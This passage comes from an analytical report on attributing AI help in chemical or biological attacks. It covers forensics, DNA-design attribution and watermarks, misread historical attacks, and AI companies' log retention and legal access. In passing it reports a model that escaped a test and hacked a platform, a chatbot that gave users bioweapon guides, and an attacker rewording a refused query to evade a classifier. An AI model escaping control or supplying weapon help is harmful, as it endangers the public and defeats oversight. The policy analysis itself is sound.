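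If chemistry, bomb fragments and flight records could not identify the person who gave an order, they would be unlikely to identify a chatbot that gave advice. The Ltamenah investigators also had samples that the OPCW had collected in Syria, which the laboratories could use for comparison. Such samples would often be missing after an attack by an individual, because somebody who makes a chemical once, in a rented garage, has no known stockpile.

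The lack of comparison material is a general problem. The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), the report of an expert group that studied the subject for two years, warns that incidents are rare, reference datasets are small and secrecy limits data sharing. Weather and storage can also alter a sample's chemical profile. The group describes chemical forensics as one element of a broader investigation.

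Chemical evidence could help test a claim about AI. Suppose a company's records show that its chatbot recommended one production route, but the impurities at the scene indicate another. The attacker evidently did not follow that advice. A match would be weaker evidence that the attacker did follow it, because the chatbot probably learned the route from published sources that the attacker could also have read. The match would be stronger evidence if the chatbot had made an unusual mistake and the same mistake had left a recognisable by-product.

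### Genetic engineering and its designers

The anthrax in the letters was not genetically engineered. If an attacker did alter an organism's genes, investigators would also have to determine whether anyone had engineered the organism (detection) and who had done it (genetic engineering attribution).

Attribution is possible because genetic engineers can usually achieve the same result in several ways. They choose which genes to use, where to get them and how to insert them. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* argues that training, experience, habits and available resources influence these choices, which together form a "methodological signature". Machine learning can detect these signatures. In 2018 one system identified the laboratory behind an engineered sequence 48% of the time, and a later one did so 70% of the time, choosing from more than a thousand laboratories.

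A public competition in 2020 then improved on both. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes how 299 teams tried to identify which laboratories had designed particular plasmids, small loops of DNA often used in genetic engineering. The data covered 81,833 plasmids from Addgene, a repository to which laboratories send their designs. The organisers put laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids into a single group, which left 1,314 possible answers. They gave the teams the correct answers for most of the plasmids and tested the teams' systems on others. They announced the results in January 2021.

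The best system ranked the correct laboratory first in 81.9% of cases and among its top ten in 94.9%. Investigators may find it more useful to know which laboratories they can safely rule out. A combination of the four winning systems needed a list of 177 candidates to have a 99% chance of including the right one. That would exclude most of the 1,314 laboratories but still leave the police many to investigate.

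The systems were less good at estimating how likely their answers were to be correct. If a system gives 90% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about ninety should be correct. For three of the four prizewinners, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 23.5 percentage points. Crook and colleagues attribute this partly to the rules, which rewarded teams for ranking the right laboratory highly and did not penalise them for misplaced confidence. A court or government would need to know how likely a particular match is to be correct, and the 81.9% figure does not give that probability.

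#### Why real samples are harder

The teams in the contest had clean data and knew that every sequence was engineered. After an attack, the samples may be degraded or the sequences incomplete, and investigators first have to find out whether anyone engineered the organism. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, existing detection systems tend to specialise in one form of engineering, such as the insertion of long foreign sequences. Some forms leave no detectable trace. Databases of supposedly natural sequences also contain mislabelled engineered ones, which makes it harder to train a system to tell the two apart.

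A system also cannot name a laboratory whose work is not in its training data. Addgene's contributors are mostly academic, and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely absent. One proposed remedy is to identify a country or region instead. In 2020, researchers at MIT identified the country of origin of engineered plasmids with over 75% accuracy across 33 countries. This approach might help locate a secret laboratory whose staff trained in ordinary laboratories nearby.

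None of this would work well for identifying a novice who has never published a sequence. Yet novices are the people most likely to need AI help. An attribution system might return no confident match, or name the laboratory whose published design the novice had copied.

AI could also make the signatures harder to interpret. If a design tool makes choices that used to reflect a scientist's training and habits, the result may resemble the tool's other designs more than the scientist's earlier work. Two strangers who used the same tool might then appear to work in the same laboratory. This would hinder efforts to trace the attacker, but it could be a clue that the attacker used AI.

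### When AI could leave a mark in the agent

Advice about a known agent leaves no distinctive mark. If a chatbot explains how to grow a natural bacterium, sequencing the bacterium's genome won't reveal that it did. The same is true of help with planning, buying equipment or choosing a target.

The output of a biological design tool can become part of the agent. If somebody builds a new protein that the tool proposed, the sequence in the victims' samples is the tool's output, perhaps with small changes. Investigators might recognise it by comparing it statistically with natural sequences and the known output of design tools, or by looking for any watermark that the developer had built into the tool.

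A watermark is a hidden pattern that a tool puts into what it produces. A tool can hide one in DNA because most of a protein's building blocks can be encoded in more than one way. It could favour certain encodings according to a secret key, leaving the protein unchanged. Anyone with the key could then test whether those encodings occur more often than expected by chance. The test can give a clear result for a long sequence, which contains many such choices, but may not for a short one. Mutations can also weaken the pattern as an organism multiplies.

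Whichever method investigators use, its error rates matter more than a single accuracy figure. A detector might, for example, recognise 90% of AI-designed sequences and wrongly flag 1% of all others. A positive result would then be 90 times as likely for an AI-designed sequence as for any other, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. If other evidence had suggested a one-in-five chance of AI design, a positive result would raise the odds from 1:4 to 90:4, a probability of about 96%. But if only one in a hundred such sequences is AI-designed, the odds after a positive result would be 90:99, a probability of about 48%, so a false alarm would be slightly more likely than a correct detection.

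A missing watermark is evidence against the use of a tool that reliably adds one, but most design tools are open-source, their developers are not required to include a watermark, and users can alter the software. Finding a watermark would not prove that the attacker used AI, because the attacker could have copied a sequence that a legitimate laboratory designed with the tool and published.

Even if investigators established that the attacker used a design tool, they would still have to ask whether the attacker needed it. An expert might have found an equally effective sequence by older methods, or a natural agent might have worked just as well. The evidence of need would be strongest if the sequence had no close natural relative and the attack depended on a property that only the new design provided. That would show that the attacker needed some design tool, but not that it had to be this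 one.

### Purchases, orders and notes

An attacker also leaves physical traces outside the agent. In the anthrax case, investigators swabbed 621 mailboxes before they identified the one the attacker had used, in Princeton, New Jersey. Printing defects on the envelopes linked them to a batch sold at post offices in Maryland and Virginia, including the one near Ivins's home. The FBI also compared some of the letters with copies from 1,014 sets of photocopier samples, but found no match. It examined 10.4 million visits to the contact pages of the targeted organisations and similar websites. Only two internet addresses met its criteria, and both belonged to programs that index the web.

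Purchase records can mislead too. Pharmacy records showed that Hatfill got refills of Cipro, an antibiotic used to treat anthrax, two days before each set of letters was mailed. This looked incriminating, but investigators eventually accepted that he had been treating a persistent sinus and bronchial infection.

The date of a purchase is often its most useful detail for determining whether AI helped an attacker. If he bought an unusual piece of equipment in March and first asked a chatbot about the process in May, the chatbot cannot have told him he needed it. If he bought it an hour after the chatbot recommended it, the recommendation probably prompted the purchase, although without the chatbot he might have learned of the equipment elsewhere a week later.

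Orders for synthetic DNA may be more informative, because the customer has to send the supplier the sequence. The supplier's records can therefore connect a design with a person and a date. If the order matches both the agent and a file that a design tool produced, investigators can trace the sequence from the tool to the attack. They would learn much less about AI's role from an order for a well-known natural gene, since anyone could have taken the sequence from a public database.

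Laboratory notes come closest to showing what a person could do unaided. The FBI used notebooks mainly to trace transfers of anthrax and to check on people with access to it, but notes can also record failed attempts, corrections and the sources of ideas. The invented attacker spent four months failing at one step before he asked Model A for help. Dated notes could confirm that he was stuck, and residues from his failed batches could confirm that the notes were accurate. If the first successful batch came after Model A's answer and differed from the earlier ones in exactly the way Model A had suggested, that would be good evidence that he used the answer.

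Many attackers will not keep laboratory notes, and those who use chatbots have less reason to. They can describe each failure to the chatbot and reread the conversation later to check what they tried. The closest equivalent to a laboratory notebook may then be the chat logs on a company's servers.

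## Why might an AI-enabled attack look like ordinary terrorism?

After some attacks, investigators might see no reason to look for chat logs. Suppose the man in the invented case had belonged to an extremist group. In his flat the police find a manifesto explaining his motive, messages from an organiser abroad who urged him on, the chemistry textbooks where he read about the method, and receipts for his equipment. This evidence seems to explain the whole attack, but it doesn't show that he had been stuck for four months until Model A found his mistake.

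An AI-enabled attack might look like ordinary terrorism because chatbots mainly supply knowledge, which an attacker can use to carry out a method that others have used before. The scene then contains evidence of the method but usually not of how the attacker learned it. His ideology, associates and purchases may seem to explain the attack fully. Investigators would then have no need to ask about AI, and could record the attack as a familiar kind of terrorism.

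A 2018 plot in Cologne shows how closely an AI-enabled attack could resemble ordinary terrorism. An Islamic State supporter made ricin, a poison, years before capable chatbots existed. German police stopped him after American intelligence alerted them to a large online order for the raw material. If someone did the same today with a chatbot's help, the police would find the same poison, order and allegiance.

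In the invented case, the manifesto and messages explain why the man wanted to attack, but not how he got a difficult procedure to work without training. The police may assume he learned it from the textbooks and never check. In several earlier attacks, investigators readily accepted a plausible explanation.

### Three attacks that investigators misread

A salmonella outbreak that began in September 1984 sickened 751 people in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. Followers of the spiritual leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune nearby, had contaminated food in ten restaurants to keep local people from voting in a county election. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) describes several facts that did not fit an ordinary outbreak. The bacteria seemed to have a single origin, yet the contaminated food differed from one restaurant to the next.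 Customers who ordered takeaway stayed well, as did guests at private banquets who ate the same food from the same kitchens. In November, investigators nevertheless blamed improper food handling.

James Weaver, a congressman from Oregon, told the House of Representatives in February 1985 that he could only conclude the salmonella outbreak was sabotage. He pointed out that the commune's medical corporation could grow the bacteria, and that local officials had fallen ill after visiting the commune. Many people called him paranoid and prejudiced. About a year after the poisonings, as the commune was collapsing under several criminal investigations, members confessed and investigators found a vial of bacteria there that matched the outbreak strain. The match was strong evidence, but nobody could make it until there was a reason to search the commune. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis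 Caused by Intentional Contamination* (Török, Tauxe and colleagues) presents the outbreak as an example of how hard such cases are to investigate.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that later attacked the Tokyo subway, released anthrax bacteria from the roof of its Tokyo headquarters in the summer of 1993. It hoped to start an epidemic, but no one is known to have caught anthrax from the release. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that neighbours made 118 complaints about a foul smell on 1 July alone. Officials asked to inspect the building, but the cult refused. The officials collected fluid from outside the building but did not test it for microbes, because they did not suspect a biological weapon. The next day the cult agreed to stop and move out, and most people forgot about the smell.

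The police learned what had caused it only after the subway attack of March 1995, when they investigated the whole cult. The public found out in May 1996. A tube of the fluid was still in storage, and in 1999, after long negotiations, the local authorities let scientists test it. The bacteria matched a strain used in Japan to vaccinate animals, which agreed with cult members' testimony about its source. Olson (1999) suggested in *Aum Shinrikyo* that casualties from the cult's biological releases might have gone unnoticed or been blamed on something else. That now seems unlikely for this release, because Takahashi and colleagues report that doctors at 39 nearby medical facilities recalled no suspicious cases, although the survey took place six years later.

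The third case involved the worst mistake. On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, near the homes of three judges hearing a lawsuit against the cult. Seven people died soon afterwards and an eighth died in 2008. The police suspected Yoshiyuki Kōno, who lived next to the car park where the truck had stopped and whose wife had fallen into a coma. The Japan Times (2014) reports that he called the emergency services at 11.09 p.m., 29 minutes before the next victim did.

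*Latency Through Uncertainty* (Ushiyama, 2018) describes how the police and newspapers at first wrongly assumed that Kōno had produced a toxic gas by accident while mixing a pesticide. A week after the attack, forensic scientists identified the gas as sarin. This should have cleared Kōno, who had neither the ingredients nor the equipment to make it, but the police began to suspect that he had made it on purpose. After he left hospital, they questioned him for two days and tried to get him to confess.

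Ushiyama argues that the Matsumoto attack was confusing because it did not resemble the terrorism Japan knew. Left-wing militants had used guns and explosives, usually against public institutions, and hostage-takers had announced their demands. Nobody claimed responsibility for this attack, and a residential street in a provincial city was an unlikely target. The police therefore turned to more familiar explanations, first an accident and then a lone killer.

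The police collected evidence against Aum during 1994. People acting for the cult had bought large quantities of sarin ingredients, and in September the police secretly obtained soil from near its buildings that contained traces of sarin. They still did not think they had enough evidence to act. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the traces on 1 January 1995, without naming the cult. In March, Aum attacked the subway, partly to disrupt a police raid it knew was coming. The police raided its premises two days later, and senior members arrested that spring admitted to the Matsumoto attack.

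#### How far the comparison goes

In these cases the authorities were wrong about what had happened or who had done it, which is a bigger mistake than overlooking a chatbot's role. The cases support only one part of the argument about AI, that investigators may settle for a familiar explanation even when some facts contradict it. In The Dalles, banquet guests stayed healthy, which contradicted the theory that careless cooks were to blame. In Matsumoto, the contents of Kōno's house contradicted the theory that he had made sarin.

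An attack with AI help might contain no such contradiction. The police could correctly identify the suspect, motive and weapon, and have nothing left unexplained that would lead them to the chatbot. In that respect, AI help would be easier to miss than the Rajneeshees' involvement was.

Confessions may not reveal much about an AI system's role either. Aum Shinrikyo's members told the police what they had sprayed because that was the crime. Someone who confesses to an attack has no particular reason to mention who or what explained one step of the preparation, unless an interviewer asks.

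Aum also shows how an attacker's background could mislead investigators. It had money, laboratories and scientists, but according to Ushiyama many of the scientists, despite their advanced degrees, were not weapons experts, and they struggled to produce any biological weapon. If a similar group succeeded today, its laboratories and degrees would seem to explain its success. Investigators would have to know how much the members could do by themselves to recognize that they had help.

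### Would nobody ask about AI today?

The last step in the argument is the weakest. Police now routinely search suspects' phones and computers, including their chat histories. Journalists quickly report when an attacker used a chatbot, as they did after the Las Vegas explosion and the Tumbler Ridge shootings, although neither attack involved an unusual weapon. A detective who finds chemistry textbooks on a suspect's shelf will probably check his chatbot account too.

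Investigators could still miss AI help if the conversations no longer exist, or if they have no suspect whose devices they can search. The lack of a suspect is most serious for biological attacks, because an outbreak can look natural. If the Rajneeshees had used a chatbot to plan their 1984 salmonella attack, nobody would have looked for the conversations for about a year, because officials blamed the outbreak on poor kitchen hygiene. A chat log might not last as long as the fluid from Aum's roof, which was kept in a refrigerator for six years.

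Even if every attack looked ordinary, a series of them might not. If AI helped many people who would otherwise have failed, there should eventually be more attacks, or more successful attacks by people without training. But biological attacks are too rare for this to show up quickly. Suppose they happened independently, at an average rate of one every two years, and AI doubled that rate. We would then expect three attacks in three years instead of one and a half. Even at the original rate, though, there would be a 19% chance of three or more in that time, so three attacks would be weak evidence that AI had made a difference.

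### What the public believes

People who want stricter limits on AI sometimes talk about a "warning shot", meaning a harmful event, short of a catastrophe, that prompts governments to act. An attack can have this effect only if people perceive AI as a cause, it comes as a surprise, and it happens early enough for a response to be useful.

Some advocates of halting the development of more powerful AI doubt that even a pandemic started with AI's help would meet the first condition. Scientists still disagree about where the 1918 influenza began, and their usual methods for tracing an outbreak would be even less useful for finding out whether AI had helped to start it. A pandemic might also make AI more popular, because governments would use it to develop treatments and track the disease. These advocates want governments to act now, so they have a reason to emphasise how unreliable warning shots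 are, but their point about perception holds whether or not one shares their view of AI.

A mistaken belief about what caused an attack can misdirect policy. Ushiyama recounts that two days after the Matsumoto attack, the newspaper Asahi Shimbun accepted the theory that it was an accident and published an editorial about dangerous chemicals in everyday life. If Japan had responded by restricting pesticides, Aum would still have been free to attack Tokyo. Similarly, a legislature that wrongly blamed a chatbot for an attack might regulate chatbots and overlook the trained accomplice whose help had been decisive.

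Public perception may also depend on who announces AI's involvement. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, compares the reactions to two hacks. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. AI did about 75% of the work, but the case drew little attention from the press or policymakers. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. By 3 August, leaders of a congressional subcommittee had asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its data.

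The essay suggests that the second case had more impact partly because the AI companies stressed its importance. That is hard to establish from two cases because, among other differences, a model that breaks out of a test without instructions is more startling than one that a criminal directs. But if the essay is right, the public might be slow to recognise AI's role in an attack, because the company best placed to announce it would also have the most to lose.

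### Giving AI too much credit

An ordinary attack is also becoming easier to mistake for an AI-enabled one. More than a billion people use AI chatbots, so most future attackers will probably have used one for something, if only to translate a message or plan a journey.

If many attackers who don't need AI use chatbots anyway, the fact that an attacker used one is only weak evidence that he needed AI. Suppose, for illustration, that every attacker who needed AI used a chatbot while preparing, and that 70% of those who didn't need it also used one. If investigators first put the chance that a particular attacker needed AI at 10%, learning that he had used a chatbot should raise their estimate only to about 14%. What he asked and what he did with the answers could change the estimate much more.

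Descriptions of AI's role in an attack can easily overstate it. One example is an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* covers groups linked to Islamic State and al-Qaeda, and calls AI's role in deadly attacks "pivotal" because AI provided information that facilitated the harm. But the entry does not compare what happened with what the attackers could have done without AI.

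An AI system wrote that assessment, and the page labels it as AI-generated, with a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. Someone who saw the word "pivotal" quoted elsewhere beside the OECD's name could easily mistake it for the finding of an investigation. As more people repeat such a claim, it becomes more familiar and so seems more plausible, even if nobody has found new evidence for it.

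Some terrorism researchers argued in May 2026 that generative AI has not fundamentally changed what terrorists can do. They said it speeds up propaganda, translation and research on targets, but there is little evidence that it has made attackers much more capable. Terrorists have generally preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get, such as knives and vehicles. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. The researchers also note that officials have warned about terrorist cyberattacks for years, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation.

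This history is a good reason to doubt that AI was necessary to a typical terrorist attack, but a weaker one when a chemical or biological attack has killed many people. If such attacks are rare because the skills are hard to acquire, an untrained person who succeeds must have found help or learned those skills somewhere, and a chatbot is one plausible source. The researchers also relied mainly on what terrorists had already done, which is limited evidence of what terrorists could do with the models released since.

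## What do AI companies' records show, and who can obtain them?

A company that runs a chatbot may still have a conversation that the attacker has deleted from his phone. In the invented case, that conversation would be the most direct evidence of what Model A contributed, because it would contain the man's description of his failing step and the answer that got him past it. The police could read it only if they knew the account existed, asked before the company erased the text, and had the legal authority to see it. If he had run a model on his own computer, no company would have a copy.

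### What a provider can hold

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the data Google collects from people who use its Gemini chatbot, including their prompts, the files and photos they upload, Gemini's answers and some of the model's intermediate reasoning. Google also collects device and browser identifiers, a rough location and details of any paid subscription. For API requests, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also mention billing history, the length of each prompt and answer, IP addresses and any safety filter a request triggered.

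Investigators need more than the text of a conversation to interpret it. Timestamps show whether the attacker asked a question before or after buying equipment. Payment details and IP addresses help establish who was using the account, and an uploaded photograph may show how far the work had progressed. Anyone who later wants to measure how much help the model could give needs to know which version the attacker used.

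Providers also record the results of their own monitoring. They run classifiers, programs that check conversations for signs of misuse, and OpenAI can store the results with the prompts and answers from its API. Companies also have records of the users they ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Such records can show what a company suspected and when. A ban alone is weak evidence that a user was dangerous, because Anthropic can also close an account for breaking its rules on which countries may use Claude.

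### Business customers and resellers

An AI company deals directly with people who use its own chatbot, but its API customers are often businesses that build the model into their own products. If the man had asked his question through a study app built on Model A, the model's developer might have known only who made the app, and investigators would have needed the app maker's records to find him.

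Some business customers also have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic must approve each customer for it, while xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, lets a team's administrator switch it on. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers. OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models if it needs to investigate a severe risk, but it notifies the customer first.

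In June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a 30-day data retention requirement for the company's most capable models, even for customers who previously had no retention. Anthropic argued that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, but many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the requirement difficult to accept. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system that looks for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The customer either stores the text or holds the only keys to an encrypted copy, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of an alert. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar plan, in which alerts go directly to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic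 also exempted eligible customers from the 30-day requirement until the new system was ready.

A warrant served on the AI company might then produce only an alert category, without the text of the conversation. Investigators would have to ask the customer for the text. That could work well if the customer is a bank and the suspect is one of its employees, but less well if the suspect runs the business that stores the records.

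Investigators who contact only Anthropic could wrongly conclude that no record exists, because Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their cloud services and may hold the records. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the cloud company processes the data on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages. Google Cloud retains prompts and responses for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days.

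### How long the records last

The table gives the main retention periods at four companies. Most come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's privacy notice. The figure for Google's API comes from a notice to paying customers that Willison (2024) quotes in *Preview*. The Grok entries come from xAI's description of its private chats and from the deletion rule as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

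| Company | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Flagged chats | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days by default |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 30 days, or 2 years if flagged |
| Google | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | 55 days for paid use |
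| xAI | Saved, except private chats (up to 30 days) | Up to 30 days | – | None with zero data retention |

Users can shorten some of these periods. Google keeps chats for only 72 hours if they are temporary or if the user has turned off the setting that saves their activity. Companies may keep data longer when the law requires it.

Companies sometimes keep the text of a chat without the user's name. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers, so a copy may last three years without any link to the person who wrote it. If users let Anthropic train its models on their chats, the company may keep the text for up to five years in a form that no longer identifies those users. When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, any uploaded file saved separately to the user's library remains.

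Under these retention periods, a conversation that the safety system missed may be the first to be deleted. Anthropic can keep a flagged API exchange for two years, but normally deletes an unflagged one within 30 days. The man in the invented case attacked six weeks after Model A answered him. If he had used an API with a 30-day limit, the exchange would have been deleted at least twelve days before the attack. The same would be true if he had used the ordinary app and deleted the chat that afternoon. A classifier could easily have missed his question, since a request to explain why a reaction keeps failing looks much like a student's.

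The records that survive can therefore be misleading. Suppose the man first asked a blunt question, which Model A refused to answer and the classifier flagged. A week later he asked about his failing step without mentioning his purpose, and got the answer he needed. A year after the attack, the company might have only the record of the refusal, and an investigator could conclude that the safeguards had worked. Billing and usage data might reveal the mistake by showing a long exchange on a day for which no text remains.

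Anthropic may also keep the safety score of a flagged chat for up to seven years, five years longer than the chat. An old score shows that a classifier found something suspicious but does not contain the question or the answer.

### How investigators get them

American investigators usually start with a preservation request, in which they ask a company to set aside a copy of an account's data while they obtain the authority to see it. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to preserve the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. A preservation request can't recover data the company has already deleted.

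OpenAI gives American agencies basic account information in response to a subpoena or court order, but requires a search warrant or its equivalent for prompts and answers. The request must clearly identify the account and specify a time period. Police can easily do this if they have the suspect's phone. After an unexplained outbreak with no suspect, they may have no account to name, and a request for everyone who had asked about a certain toxin would not meet OpenAI's conditions.

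Foreign investigators often need another government's help to obtain records. OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so French police investigating a user in Lyon would normally send a mutual legal assistance request through the Irish authorities. Police outside the United States may have to use a similar treaty to get records from the American company, although OpenAI sometimes answers foreign orders directly. These procedures can be slow, and investigators have little time to start one if records are deleted after 30 days.

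A company may also disclose data without a warrant if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Investigators could use this exception just after an attack, if they feared a second release. They couldn't use it months later to find out whether AI had contributed to the attack, because the emergency would be over.

Keeping a data demand secret can be a problem while an accomplice is still at large. OpenAI tells users about a government demand before handing over their data, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone. The US government has separate powers to demand data in national security cases, and companies can disclose little about how often it uses them. Anthropic reports only that it received between 0 and 99 such demands in 2024.

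Victims who sue can seek a company's records by civil subpoena. OpenAI (2026) has published a procedure for these subpoenas, under which it notifies users, where possible, before disclosing their data. State governments can also subpoena a company they are investigating. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a group of states had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into possible harm to users.

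#### How often governments ask

Government requests to OpenAI for user data are rising quickly from a low level. The company received 13 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2024, 75 in the second half of 2025 and, according to its *Trust & transparency*, 146 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, requests for other account data rose from 57 to 620 and emergency requests from 1 to 28.

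A request does not always produce data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of its 75 content requests, but only one of its ten emergency requests. Anthropic received far fewer requests in that period: 2 for content, 20 for other account data and 7 for preservation. It had received none for content or other account data in the previous six months. The companies count requests by legal type, so the totals don't show how many concerned weapons.

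#### The New York Times order

A court can also stop a company from deleting data. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted. The order covered the chats of a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI complied but challenged the order, arguing that it conflicted with the company's privacy standards. The requirement to keep new data ended that September.

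A judge could make a similar order after a mass-casualty attack. It would preserve only the records the company still had when the order was made, so in the invented case even an order made the morning after the attack could have come too late. The 2025 order also preserved no records for API customers who had zero data retention, because OpenAI had stored nothing for them.

### Do companies have to report dangerous users?

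All these procedures begin when someone requests records. A company that notices a dangerous conversation can also report it to the police before anyone asks, but it often has no duty to do so.

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into ChatGPT users who had asked about biological weapons and poisons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that there were hundreds of these users. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Mediafax reports that one user who asked how to make ricin also mentioned killing their parents. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities.

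The bans may have stopped some users from getting more help, but they did not alert the police to the people banned. If one of those people had later attacked someone, OpenAI might have been the only organisation that knew about the earlier questions. Investigators who did not know about the account would have had no reason to send a preservation request.

As of July, no US federal rule required AI companies to report people who asked a model how to injure or kill. By contrast, companies must report apparent images of child sexual abuse, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026.

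The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life. It is less clear how far this duty covers private conversations with a chatbot, and Anthropic regards only certain features of Claude.ai as covered by the act.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These include harm from a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to which a model materially contributed, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. A user asking a worrying question is not an incident and does not trigger the duty. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that was publicly available elsewhere in substantially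 similar form. A developer deciding whether to report would therefore have to consider the public-information defence before anyone had sued it.

Company policies mostly permit disclosure without promising it. OpenAI says it "may" disclose data in an emergency, and Anthropic's position is similar. In October 2026, Australian police arrested a man who had allegedly told Claude that he would shoot children at a childcare centre in Sydney. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) reports that Interpol had flagged the conversations, which suggests that the police received a warning without a local investigator having to request it. The man's lawyer called the messages a stress-induced outburst.

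### What one company's records can miss

An attacker may use several accounts or several companies' models, either to hide or for innocent reasons. Each provider then sees only part of the work, and the missing records can reverse a conclusion about causation. Suppose Model A's records show that on a Tuesday it explained the man's mistake to him. If Model B had given him the same explanation on Monday, he already knew the answer when he asked Model A. Investigators who obtained only Model A's log would blame the wrong company. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in OpenAI's privacy policy that allows it to share data about users' interactions with "industry peers". Companies could therefore compare records in principle, but somebody would first have to suspect a connection.

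The name on an account may also be false or belong to somebody else. Anthropic has seen people misuse its models with credentials stolen from business customers. In such a case, the log would record the questions under the account of an employee who never typed them. Investigators can check the account against other evidence, such as IP addresses, payment records and the files on a seized phone. A photograph of the suspect's own workbench in the chat would link him to the account even if he signed up under a false name.

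The company may also be under investigation, as OpenAI was over the Florida State University suspect's chat history. The states' subpoena came days after OpenAI had filed for a stock-market listing. A company in that position has good reason to emphasise the questions its model refused. Even if it hides nothing, the evidence can be incomplete, because OpenAI provides only the data that a legal request specifies. If the warrant covers prompts and answers but not classifier results or enforcement decisions, investigators may never learn that the company had noticed the user months earlier.

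### The privacy objection

Investigators would miss less if companies kept every conversation for years and reported every alarming one, but users would lose privacy over what they tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Levenson reports in *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* that these conversations have none of the legal protection that covers what people tell a doctor, lawyer or therapist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called this a "huge issue". He would accept some loss of privacy for public safety, but fears that governments would go too far. Nils Gilman, a historian, argues that people who use a chatbot as they would use a doctor or lawyer should get similar protection.

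Wider reporting would also lead companies to report many harmless people to the police. Suppose that ten of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that a classifier flags nine of them and one in every 100,000 of the others. Of the roughly 1,009 resulting reports, fewer than 1% would concern someone planning an attack. The rest might include novelists, toxicology students and people testing the software. Human reviewers could remove many of these reports, but they would have to read private conversations.

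Keeping records is easier to defend than reporting them, because nobody has to read a stored conversation unless there is a reason. OpenAI already stores some business customers' conversations in encrypted logs and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. A court could then order access after an attack without OpenAI's staff having read everyone's messages beforehand. The stored text could still be stolen, or read by a future government that accepts more reasons for doing so, and both risks grow the longer the text is kept. Keeping records for a few months would have been enough in the invented case, but not for an attacker who took two years.

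## What evidence remains if the attacker ran an open-weight model?

If the man in the invented case had put his question to an open-weight model on his own laptop, the model's developer would have no log of it, but other records could remain. The laptop may still contain the conversation, and the website that supplied the model may have a record of who downloaded it. If he rented computing power or used a company that hosts open-weight models, that company may have records too.

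The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it after they download it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that developers cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand. Nobody is therefore likely to warn the police about a user who runs a model at home, and the police will usually learn of it only once they have a suspect and his devices.

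### What remains on the device

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined three popular programs for running language models on an ordinary computer. LM Studio is a desktop application with a chat window. Ollama runs a model in the background and takes questions from a command line or other software. Both rely on the third program, llama.cpp, which people can also use directly.

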